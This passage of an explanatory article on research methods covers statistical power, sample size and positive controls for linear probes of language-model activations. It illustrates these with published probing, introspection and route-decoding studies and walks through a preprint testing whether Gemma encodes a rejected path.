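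A sparse probe may gain little because the researcher still has to pick its 16 or 128 features from at least 16,000, and a small sample makes that choice unreliable. The autoencoder may also represent the variable poorly. One feature recognised mentions of a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. Sparse probes could also help on some datasets without raising the average, because validation scores from scarce data may be too noisy to show researchers which datasets those are. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the network's own features might give only a mild advantage.

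### Telling the score from chance

Once the probe is trained, the number of test examples determines how small an advantage over chance the researcher can detect. For a balanced yes-or-no variable and a probe with true accuracy p, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power with

test examples ≈ [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

A score counts as a detection if it lies at least 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. The probe's expected score must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold for 80% of repeated studies to exceed it.

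| True accuracy of the fitted probe | Independent test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,860 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

A two-sided test, which the earlier example of 100 sentences assumed, needs about 780 examples instead of 620 to detect 55%.

Shortages of training and test data compound each other. An ideal linear probe would read the D = 2 variable with 84% accuracy, but with round noise and 100 training examples per class, the fitted probe has a true accuracy of only 59%. With 100 test examples, it would have to score at least 59% to count as a detection, so the study would miss this easily decodable variable about half the time.

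AUROC makes better use of test examples than accuracy does because it uses how high each example scores, not just which side of the threshold it falls on. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an accuracy of 53.5%. Detecting that signal takes about 820 examples with AUROC and about 1,230 with accuracy.

Cross-validation lets a researcher use every example for both training and testing. It divides the data into parts, and each part serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the others. But these probes share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent, and the textbook formula for the spread of chance scores may be wrong. The preprint *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured the spread with a null control, running its whole analysis on noise features, and then set its detection threshold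 using a spread 1.4 times the textbook value. A study needs about twice as many examples to detect the same effect when the spread is that much larger.

### Ten wordings of one question

These calculations count independent examples. Suppose a researcher writes 62 scenarios and words each in ten ways, which gives 620 test items. If the probe classifies one wording of a scenario correctly, it will probably classify the other nine correctly too, so they add little information about how it would do on a new scenario. With m variants of each item, and a correlation of ρ between the probe's results on variants of the same item,

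effective number of examples = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 620 items are equivalent to about 113 independent ones, and the smallest accuracy the study can reliably detect rises from 55% to about 62%. Even an unlimited number of wordings would be equivalent to only 124 independent items, so the researcher would do better to write more scenarios. The same problem arises with several tokens from one sentence or several positions from one game. Noël's finding that more test items hardly improve a comparison based on one prompt wording has a similar explanation, since all the items share that wording.

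A researcher who treats variants of the same scenario as independent will overstate what a null result rules out. They will also get more false positives, especially if those variants are split between the training and test sets. They can avoid both errors by keeping all variants of a scenario on the same side of the split and resampling whole scenarios when calculating uncertainty. *Outcome Monitors* had four models attempt the same 80 tasks, and it resampled tasks instead of treating the 320 attempts as independent.

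### Searching many layers

Researchers seldom know which layer encodes a variable, so they often test them all. If a 32-layer network didn't encode the variable and the layers' results were independent, testing each layer at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 81% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 32 tests, detecting a probe with 55% accuracy then takes about 1,440 test examples instead of 620. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. The same correction for 480 tests would require about 2,070 examples.

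When the number of examples is fixed, the correction raises the minimum detectable effect instead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculated this minimum for 100 paired observations. A single comparison could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, but after correction for 666 comparisons between 37 models, the difference had to be 0.48. An effect between those values might count as a null result only because the study made more comparisons, even with the same amount of data for each.

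Dividing the 5% by the number of layers is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to succeed or fail together. A better method is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search many times, recording the best layer's score each time. The 95th percentile of these scores is a threshold that accounts for the number of layers and their similarity. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on validation data and test only that layer on new examples. Testing one layer needs no correction, so 620 test examples are enough again, but the validation set must be large enough to identify a good layer.

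### Planning the sample size

So far the comparison has been with chance, but a probe often has to beat a baseline that is already well above 50%. When both classify the same test items, only those on which exactly one of them is right show which is better. For a one-sided test,

test examples ≈ 6.2 × share of items on which exactly one is right / (difference in accuracy)².

Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 1,550 examples if that share is 10%, and about 4,600 if it is 30%.

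When no formula fits, a researcher can estimate power by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought this method to wide attention in language research. The researcher assumes an effect size, generates thousands of artificial datasets with that effect, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of datasets in which the test detects the effect in the right direction. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 only about 30% of the time.

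Card and colleagues found that low power was common in published comparisons of language models. On SST-2, a test set of 1,821 sentences, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power. The average improvement claimed in papers was 0.57 points. They also warn against calculating power afterwards from the effect a study observed. In a null result, that effect is small almost by definition, so the calculated power is always low and adds nothing to the test result. The effect size used to calculate power should come from earlier work or be the smallest effect that would matter.

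In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used power analysis to estimate how much data a researcher needs to distinguish two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two networks. The researcher runs a small pilot study, halves the difference in accuracy between the set-ups, and puts the result into a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far a fitted classifier's accuracy can fall below the best possible accuracy. Solving the bound for the number of training examples gives the recommended size. They tried this on sentence-level tasks from the collection that includes Conneau and colleagues' tense task, and checked the recommendations by simulation.

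| Comparison | Recommended training examples | Size that gave 80% power in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy, detecting swapped words | 17,000–50,000 | 1,024 training, 256 test |
| BERT and averaged word vectors, tense | 158,000–4,600,000 | 16,384 training, 4,096 test |
| Linear and two-layer probe, detecting swapped words | 800,000–7,800,000 | Not reached with 65,600 training, 16,400 test |

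The recommendations in the first two rows were sufficient but far larger than necessary, and they varied widely with the pilot. For tense, pilots of different sizes gave differences between 0.9 and 4.9 percentage points. The recommendation depends on the inverse square of the difference, so it varied 29-fold. In the third row, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two probes don't really differ and that the recommendation is meaningless.

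The bound also contains a mistake. It depends on the number of possible probes, which the paper counts as 2³² × (D + 1) for a probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, where D is the number of dimensions. Since every weight can vary independently, the correct number is (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹. For BERT's 768 dimensions, correcting this makes the recommended sample sizes about 350 times larger. A recommendation of 22,000 examples becomes nearly 8 million, so the bound is of no practical use here. The simulations don't depend on the bound and are the more useful part of the work.

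Simulations based on a pilot can also be misleading. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a preprint on a different subject, projected its power from five pairs of measurements. When it extended the sample to twelve, the new items varied more than the first five, and the minimum detectable effect was larger than projected. A worse defect was that its original plan required p < 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five pairs. The smallest p-value this test can give with five pairs is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the study could not have met its own criterion however large the effect was. A probing study has the same problem if it uses this test to compare two methods over five random seeds.

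### Reporting what the study could have detected

A null result is much more informative if the researcher reports the minimum detectable effect beside it. *Outcome Monitors* uses a simple table that lists the number of pairs, the observed difference and the minimum detectable effect for each control experiment. One row gives 114 pairs, an observed difference of −2.63 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of 18 points. A reader can see from this row that the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 10 points.

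The minimum detectable effect also needs to be compared with the largest possible effect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which studies how well markets of AI agents pool information, makes this comparison for a change in the agents' prompts. In its hardest condition, the typical prediction error was 0.69 and the study could detect a change as small as 0.36, so the paper treats the null result as informative. In an easier condition, the error was only 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38, so the study might have missed even a prompt change that eliminated the error. The paper draws no conclusion from that null result.

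A power calculation for a probe should include the training data as well as the test data. Suppose a study uses 800 training examples per class and 400 independent test examples, and its probe scores 51%. With that many test examples, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fitted probe whose true accuracy is 56%. But if the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the noise has equal variance in every direction, a probe trained on so few examples reaches 56% only if an ideal linear probe would reach about 70%. The study could therefore easily have missed a variable that an ideal linear probe would decode with 65% accuracy. Real noise varies between directions, so the 70% is only a rough guide. Planting a signal of known strength in the activations gives a more direct estimate of what the study could detect.

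## How can researchers show that a probe would have found the variable?

Power calculations depend on assumptions that researchers can test with a positive control. Positive controls differ in how much of the procedure they test and in how closely the known signal resembles the one researchers are looking for.

### Four kinds of positive control

The weakest control is to probe for a related variable that the network certainly encodes. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes can easily detect which squares are empty. Testing this would have exposed errors in the recordings or code, such as misaligned labels, but the same probes would still have missed the colour of the discs. Success on one variable doesn't show that the probe suits another that is encoded differently.

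Planting a signal is more informative because the researcher sets its size. The simplest method starts with real activations and random labels. The researcher picks a unit vector u, adds (δ/2)u to every activation vector with one label and subtracts it from every vector with the other. They fit and test the probe exactly as in the study, then repeat the whole procedure with different directions, random labels and values of δ. The test's power at a given δ is the share of runs at that δ in which it detects the signal.

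The formula for round noise gives a rough idea of the resulting curve. The table assumes 4,096 dimensions, 800 training examples per class and 400 test examples.

| Accuracy of an ideal linear probe | Chance that the study detects the signal |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15% |
| 65% | 39% |
| 69% | 77% |
| 77% | nearly 100% |

Planting signals in real activations produces the same kind of curve without assuming anything about the noise.

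An even better control is a network that researchers have trained to encode the variable, or one where they have written the variable into the weights. In a trained network, training determines how the variable is encoded, so researchers don't have to assume that it lies along one direction.

The strongest control is to run the entire study, including the choice of layer, the data cleaning and the decision rule, on a network known to contain the variable. A signal can be lost at any of these steps. For instance, if Sahoo and colleagues had planted a signal marking the kind of reasoning, their correction for format would have deleted it, and they would have seen the problem.

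### Power curves from planted signals

*Excess Separability*, the single-author preprint on detecting benchmark questions in a model's training data, reports a full power curve. Its method compares how well probes separate suspect questions from clean ones at different depths of the network. The signals were planted in artificial activations from two simulators, one with independent layers and one with several features of real transformers, such as noise that accumulates from layer to layer.

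At a planted effect of 1.5, the method detected the signal in 86% of runs with the first simulator and 78% with the second. It detected the signal in every run at an effect of 3 and had low power below about 1. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 runs, so the gap between 86% and 78% could be chance. These effect sizes are in the simulators' own units, but 80% power required the probe's accuracy to rise by roughly one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the probe's best layer.

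The preprint then applied the method to real models whose developers had deliberately included test questions in the training data, either 7 or 50 times. None of the four tests reliably detected the included questions. One had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after a correction for a source of noise not included in the simulations.

The noise came from the method's baseline, which depends on the surface feature used to split the clean questions. In the simulations, that feature closely matched the real differences between questions, so the baseline was stable. On real text, the feature was only a rough proxy, and the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.30²) to √(1 + 1.56²) times that of the null distribution, or about 1.6 to 1.9 times. An effect must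 be larger by the same factor to be detected as reliably, so the simulated power curve overstated the method's power on real text.

Even the contaminated models are an imperfect control. Their developers know that the training data included the questions, but nobody knows whether the models' activations encode that a question is familiar. The null result could mean that the method is too weak or that these models don't encode familiarity.

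In the unreviewed single-author preprint *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) planted signals in real measurements. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and saved copies during training. Truong then disturbed each copy by tripling weight decay, the setting that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. The aim was to match copies from different training runs that would respond alike.

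Fifteen measures of the weights, activations and gradients improved the matching by 16.1% over a baseline that used only the size of the weights and the losses, but chance could explain an improvement this large. When Truong shuffled the part of the measures that the baseline couldn't predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

Truong planted a signal in every measure to find out what this test could have detected. The signal was the part of the true response that the baseline couldn't predict.

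| Strength of planted signal | Improvement in matching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 27.2% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% |

At a strength of 0.5, about 20% of shuffled versions still matched or beat the result. At a strength of 1, fewer than 2% did, so Truong counts this as the detection threshold. On a common scale the threshold was 0.710, while the signal in the real measures was 0.092, so the planted signal had to be about 7.7 times as strong. (Truong tried no strengths between 0.5 and 1, so the real threshold may be somewhat lower.)

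Truong concludes in the abstract that the control makes "simple insensitivity an unlikely explanation" for the null result. The curve supports only a narrower claim, which Truong also makes in the body of the paper, that the measures contain no linear signal as strong as the planted one. The measures do contain a weaker signal, and the test would probably have missed a planted signal of that size, so low sensitivity is still a good explanation for the null result.

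A planted control is more convincing when it has the form that the hypothesis predicts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also a single-author preprint, studied why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave much more widely. On one account, the model's loss is unusually flat along certain "persona" directions, so training can move the model along them with little increase in loss. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly as tᵏ with the distance t, where k is 2 for an ordinary minimum and higher for a flat one. Nadaf's fitting method estimated k as 4.00 for a planted case with k = 4, and as between 2.000 and 2.002 for the real directions. A direction with k = 2 can still be nearly flat, but Nadaf measured the curvature separately and found that the total was about seven times as large for the persona directions as for random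 ones.

### When the control itself fails

A positive control can fail because the method is insensitive or because the known signal isn't what the researcher thought. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a preprint, contains an example of the latter. It asks whether sparse-autoencoder features do what their labels suggest. If a feature tends to be active just before a certain word, does removing the feature make that word harder to predict? The test compares the damage to predictions of that word with the damage elsewhere:

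score = (extra loss on the word − extra loss elsewhere) / standard error of the difference.

A feature passes if its score exceeds 1.96 and removing it increases the loss on the word. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels. The other 55% might have no specific effect, or the test might have missed their effects.

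As a positive control, the paper calculated for each word the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect that word's score. Removing that direction should harm predictions of that word more than predictions of other words. The table compares the results with those for the real features in Pythia, a family of small language models.

| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong effect | Real features that passed |
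|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, the test detected only 7% of the controls, although 42% of the real features passed it. The detection rate was low because the controls were faulty, not because the test hardly works at that layer. In 93% of cases, removing the calculated direction damaged predictions of the word less than other predictions, so there was no specific effect for the test to detect. The calculation may have failed because it describes tiny changes, and removing a whole direction is a large one.

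The paper therefore relies on the two layers of the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the controls overall and found an effect in 40% of the real features. If real effects were as easy to detect as the controls, about 44% of the real features (0.40/0.90) would have an effect.

Features that influence their word are probably harder to detect than the controls. A second test activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether its word became easier to predict. Of the 222 features that had failed the removal test, 100 passed this one. Some of these passes may be spurious, because the second test had no matched controls and measured a slightly different effect. Even so, a 90% detection rate for controls doesn't mean that the removal test finds 90% of the features that influence their word.

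A control that fails for either reason leaves the null result uninterpretable, as when known moral directions in OLMo scored below random ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also reports an attempt to audit a program that labels changes of approach in a model's written reasoning. The audit used a smaller language model than the program's developers had, because of hardware limits. The positive control joined two solutions to the same problem, so it contained a definite change of approach. It scored an AUROC of 0.39, below chance, and the paper rightly drew no conclusion from the near-chance scores of the null controls.

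### Can a model report changes to its own activations?

Research on introspection in language models shows how much a null result can depend on its controls. In the main method, concept injection, a researcher first finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by subtracting average activations, as Noël did for evaluation awareness. The researcher then adds this direction to the activations at one layer while the model reads a question about whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In control runs, the researcher asks the same question without injecting anything.

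Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that the company's models sometimes detect and name an injected concept. Under the strictest criterion, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the concept correctly, and do so immediately, before the model could infer the concept from its own text. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

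An independent researcher later tried the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one of the largest open models, and found no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80. The write-up is informal and unreviewed. At low injection strengths, the model wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The injections therefore affected the model's output, so the null result was not simply a failure to inject the concept.

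But the replication had no control to show that any model could have passed with this set-up. The researcher had compressed the weights to 8-bit numbers to fit the available hardware, used different injection software from Lindsey's and tested only two concepts. The main experiment also ran only 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt format. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in only one combination would fail all 20 trials there about 1% of the time, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail them all 36% of the time. The result is good evidence against an ability like that of Claude Opus for these two concepts, but not against a weaker or more selective one.

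Lederman and Mahowald (2026) partly replicated Lindsey's result. The large open models they tested could detect that something was unusual without identifying the injected concept. The strict criterion counts such an answer as a failure, so a study that reports only the strict score can miss a model's ability to detect the injection.

### A null result with a trained control

Ferrara (2026) set out to show that the test in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, an unreviewed preprint, could have detected introspection. Ferrara altered activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether their computation had changed. For comparison, Ferrara asked the same question in sham runs with no alteration.

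Ferrara first checked that there was something to report by training a linear probe to distinguish altered from unaltered runs, using 144 activation vectors from the layer of the intervention. On 48 other vectors, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. None of 200 refits on shuffled labels did as well in either model. A few layers later, probes made no errors on the 48 test vectors, so the intervention had become easier to detect by the time the models were about to answer.

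The probe could show only that the activations contained the information. To test whether the question and the scoring could register a correct report, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham runs and tested it with 100 new directions. The trained model reported all 100 interventions and gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so the true rates of misses and false alarms are each probably below 3%.

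The untrained models' answers were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. Ferrara used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated limit, and put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on this kind of event, and that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

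The controls make this much stronger than an ordinary null result, but the conclusion is broader than the data support. The 11,216 pairs came from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models had 508 pairs, or about 64 per model. If a model often gives false alarms, 64 pairs could be too few to detect that it reports changes 20 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs.

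The limit of 0.15 points is also tight partly because the answers hardly varied. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on essentially every trial. For yes-or-no answers, an AUROC of 0.5007 means that, across 11,216 pairs, the models reported a change in about 16 more altered runs than sham runs. If they had answered "yes" half the time, the same number of pairs would have given a limit of about 0.6 points. The precision therefore applies to the answers the models gave, and it depends on excluding answers that the software couldn't parse. Counting those as "no change" shifted the main estimate by 32 times its own size and reversed its sign.

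As with Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its report still carried some useful information. Ferrara found that the model's confidence in its "no change" answer was lower after an intervention and separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

The trained model was also an undemanding control. Its interventions replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, whereas the preprint describes the graded series for the main test as multiplying activations by a factor. A perfect score on the first kind of intervention doesn't show how weak an ability the test could detect on the second. Neither kind carries a concept that a model could name, so the null result doesn't contradict Lindsey's result.

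### Natural signals may be harder to find

Passing most positive controls shows only that the study would have found signals like the planted one. A planted signal is usually stronger and simpler than a natural one, and it is often linear because adding a direction to the activations is the easiest way to plant it.

Testing a probe on an added signal can mislead researchers. A network trained on Othello stores the colour of the pieces in a form that a linear probe can't read, however strong the signal. If a researcher adds a "black" or "white" direction to the activations, the probe will find it. When the same probe finds nothing in the original activations, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they contain no information about colour.

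Researchers can test their probes by planting signals in several formats. To imitate the encoding in the Othello model, the researcher gives each example a random value s of +1 or −1, then stores s along one direction and s times the label along another, so that neither predicts the label alone. If a linear probe fails on this control and a two-layer probe succeeds, a null result from the two-layer probe rules out this kind of encoding, but one from the linear probe does not. Researchers can also place the signal on a circle or spread it across many directions.

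Researchers also need to vary the strength of the signal. Lowering it until the method fails gives a threshold, which they can compare with the strength of natural variables in the same network. If known variables such as tense or topic are several times stronger than the threshold, the method would probably have detected a variable of similar strength. In a trained control, researchers can vary the amount of training. For example, Ferrara could have tested copies of Qwen2.5-7B after 10, 50 and 200 training examples to find out how reliable a model's reports must be before the test detects them.

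Researchers can also test a probe on a network they have built to compute known variables. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. A program might count how often each token occurs or check whether brackets match. The researcher knows which layer computes each variable, how the weights encode it and what the network uses it for, so a probe that misses the variable has produced a false negative.

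A probe's success on a compiled network is less reassuring, because the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions and there is no interference from the thousands of other things that a trained language model computes. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by compressing compiled networks so that variables had to share dimensions. A researcher could also add noise recorded from a real model. Both steps make the control more realistic, but compression requires further training, which can change how the network encodes a variable, so the researcher has to check afterwards that the variable is still there.

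## What happened when a search for unchosen paths in a language model found nothing?

A language model that picks one of two routes may have traced both or only the one it picked, and its answer is the same either way. In *Before the Choice*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, Sion (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations encode the route it rejects. The first result was null, and Sion spent most of the study working out why, revising the explanation several times.

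The idea for the search came from a study of rats. In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) decoded a rat's location from the activity of its brain cells while the rat paused at a fork. The decoded location swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other.

Two studies had already found related results in language models. In one, *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs that each had two correct paths and one decoy. They compressed the activations for the prompt into short codes and measured how much information these carried about the correct path that the model did not output. On short paths, the codes carried 7.60 and 6.29 times as much information about that path as about the decoy under the two training methods.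 On long paths, the ratios were only 1.45 and 1.82.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B on ten maths problems. At each token of the model's reasoning, they sampled many continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted these probabilities with a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe on another model's activations for the same text. Ten problems is a very small sample, and both probes' task was easier because the test tokens came from the same solutions as the training tokens.

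### Two routes and a hidden target

Sion's model had to choose between two actions, A and B, each starting a separate route to a reward. For example, A might lead through the states dax, wug and fep to a reward of 9, and B through kib, zol and mer to a reward of 4. The prompt gave the rules one step at a time ("kib leads to zol"), so the model had to link them. The correct answer is A, and the probe's target is zol, the second state on the rejected route.

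Sion first chose the last state on the rejected route as the probe's target. In all 300 pilot worlds, this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have found it by locating the smallest number, without any information about routes, so Sion changed the target before recording any activations.

The model also had to be able to do the task. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in only 9 of 16 worlds with two-step routes, below the required 70%. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B-it chose correctly in all 40 worlds, then in all 60 in a second check, and in 48 of 60 with the four-step routes used in the main test. Sion kept only worlds in which it chose correctly, which makes it less likely that a null result came from the model failing to follow the graph. But the model may not need the rejected route to choose correctly. It could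 start from the highest reward, trace the rules backwards to A or B and never follow the other branch.

### The preregistered test

The names of the states were arbitrary and differed between groups of worlds, so Sion couldn't train an ordinary classifier with one output per state. Instead, the probe compared the model's activations with a vector for each of six candidate names and picked the best match:

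score of a name = (Uᵀh) · (Vᵀe)

Here h is the 5,376-number activation vector at the last token before the answer, and e is the average of the model's input embeddings for the tokens in the name. Input embeddings are the vectors the network starts from before it has processed any context. The matrices U and V, fitted on the training data, reduce h and e to eight numbers each, and the score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers.

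Sion tested the probe on pairs of worlds that had the same correct choice but differed in the rejected route. The probe had to find the target in both worlds, and independent guesses among six names would do this 2.8% of the time (1/36). To succeed, the probe had to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95% interval lay above zero. Sion fixed the probe and this rule in advance and then opened the test set once. It contained 293 usable pairs from 200 families, each a set of variants of one original world.

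| Baseline | Paired accuracy of baseline | Probe (0.020) minus baseline, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of probe on the prompt's average embedding | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) |
| Same probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) |
| Seven text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Identifying other states and eliminating them | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) |

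The probe failed in three of the four comparisons. Judging by the width of the second interval, the study had enough test data to reliably detect an improvement of about 3 percentage points over the shuffled version, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The task also left room for improvement, because the text baseline was 80 points below a perfect score, which was possible in principle since the full prompt always determines the target.

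The failure was unsurprising, since the probe had already scored only 0.030 on the development data, against 0.156 for the text features. Sion ran the test anyway because the plan didn't allow changes to the probe at that stage. Following the plan protected the test from selective reporting, but it also used up the only sealed test set on a probe that nobody had shown to work.

### Names the probe couldn't read

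Sion then returned to the development data and tried easier targets. Linear probes read the model's choice from its activations with 0.97 to 1.00 accuracy, depending on the layer, and the difference between the two rewards with about 0.93 accuracy. The recordings were therefore sound, and the activations contained information about the decision.

The original probe, however, did little better than chance at finding the first state on the *chosen* route, even though the prompt prints that state's name beside the action and a simple text-based method found it easily. Because the probe missed this name, it can't provide evidence about a state two steps down the other route.

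The problem was the fixed name vectors. The activation before the answer may indicate a state by its role or its place in the prompt, but the average embedding of an arbitrary name contains neither. If so, the probe had to learn a general mapping from activations to spellings, using 226 training families. It seems to have memorised the training data instead. Probes of the same kind for four other states were right 80–93% of the time on the training data but only 24–31% of the time on new families, where guessing gives 17%. Sion had these figures before opening the test set. With a positive control, they would have been a reason to stop.

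Sion had used fixed vectors because, once the model has read the rules, its activations at a name may already contain part of the solution, which a probe could pick up. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with activations recorded where the prompt first leads to each name, the probe found the first chosen state 96% of the time. It reached about 0.69 paired accuracy on the rejected target, which looked like a positive result.

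### A target found by elimination

Each world had only two states at the second step, one on each route, so anything that identifies the chosen state also identifies the rejected one. Sion built a decoder that predicted the chosen state and then picked the other one. Its paired accuracy was 0.818, higher than the 0.688 of the probe that predicted the rejected state directly.

A network that encoded only its chosen route could therefore have produced the whole result. The new name vectors were also a problem, because a linear model given only these vectors and the language model's choice, without the activation before the answer, still scored 0.571. Sion had already written the protocol for a second preregistered test but cancelled it, because more data can't separate two explanations that predict the same scores.

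### Matched worlds

In the redesigned graphs, the first state on each route led to two further states. One continued to the reward, and the other began a dead end of the same length. Suppose kib, on the rejected route, leads to both zol and mer. In one world zol leads to the reward, and in its matched partner mer does. The chosen route and the set of names stay the same, so a probe can no longer predict which of the two leads to the reward by identifying the chosen states.

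Sion made the change by swapping the names at the start of two rules. In the strict condition, these rules came after the places where the prompt first leads to zol and mer. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for both names had to be identical in the two worlds. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found them identical to the last bit.

A decoder that uses only the name vectors and the model's choice must then give the same answer in both worlds. It will be right in exactly one, so its accuracy is 50%. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from the activation before the answer. That still wouldn't show that the model had traced the rejected route forwards, since it could have worked backwards from the reward. In the looser condition, the changed rules came earlier and the name vectors could differ.

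The redesign also needed a different chance level. Sion had planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds and compare the share with 25%, the expected value for two independent guesses. But the two guesses need not be independent. If a probe gives the same answer in a share s of the pairs, and is right in both worlds in a share q of the others, then

share of pairs with both right = (1 − s)q

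accuracy per world = s/2 + (1 − s)q.

A probe that always gives opposite answers (s = 0) but has no information (q = 0.5) is right in both worlds in 50% of pairs. In Sion's simulation of this case, the planned test reported a discovery every time. The test could also have missed a real signal. With s = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the probe is right in both worlds in only 24% of pairs, which looks like chance, although its accuracy per world is 59%.

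Sion switched to accuracy per world before recording activations for the new worlds. An uninformed probe scores 50% on this measure whatever the value of s. The new test accounted for the dependence between worlds in a family by randomly reversing the sign of each family's average advantage over 50% many times to see what chance could produce. On simulated data without a signal, it gave false positives in 2.2–2.5% of cases, as intended.

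### A failed control and a larger run

The first run on 2,000 matched worlds gave an accuracy of 0.479 for the rejected route in the strict condition. This time Sion had set a positive control in advance, which required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen route among twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. The probe was right only 39.9% of the time, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive.

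Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Sion had picked the layer where the probe scored best on the rejected route, but all of those scores were close to chance, so the choice depended on noise. The chosen layer was 56, near the end of a network that has 60 layers according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. At layer 40, the same control reached 0.752 with 852 worlds of training data, and its score was still rising as data was added, up from 0.394 with about 218 worlds and 0.621 with 421.

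Sion added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer using the positive control, so the choice no longer depended on noise in the rejected-route scores. The new data provided 100 families for choosing the layer and 200 others for evaluation.

| Evaluation in the larger run | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First chosen state, among twelve | 0.886 | 0.855–0.915 |
| Continuation of the chosen route | 0.756 | 0.720–0.795 |
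| Continuation of the rejected route, strict condition | 0.521 | 0.480–0.557 |
| Continuation of the rejected route, looser condition | 0.703 | 0.648–0.758 |

Both controls passed, but the result for the rejected route in the strict condition was consistent with chance (p = 0.18, from 141 families). The width of its interval suggests that the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55 or 56%. It would almost certainly have detected a signal as easy to read as the chosen continuation.

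The comparison with the chosen route is weaker than it appears in the table. The score of 0.756 includes worlds in which the name vectors could differ between partners, so it doesn't show how sensitive the probe was under strict conditions. Sion later found 26 families in which the vectors for the chosen route happened to be identical too. The probe scored 0.712 on these, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827. This is the study's most relevant control, but it is small and Sion selected it after seeing the data. The model may encode its chosen route more accessibly than the rejected one, but Sion treats this as a hypothesis for a new study.

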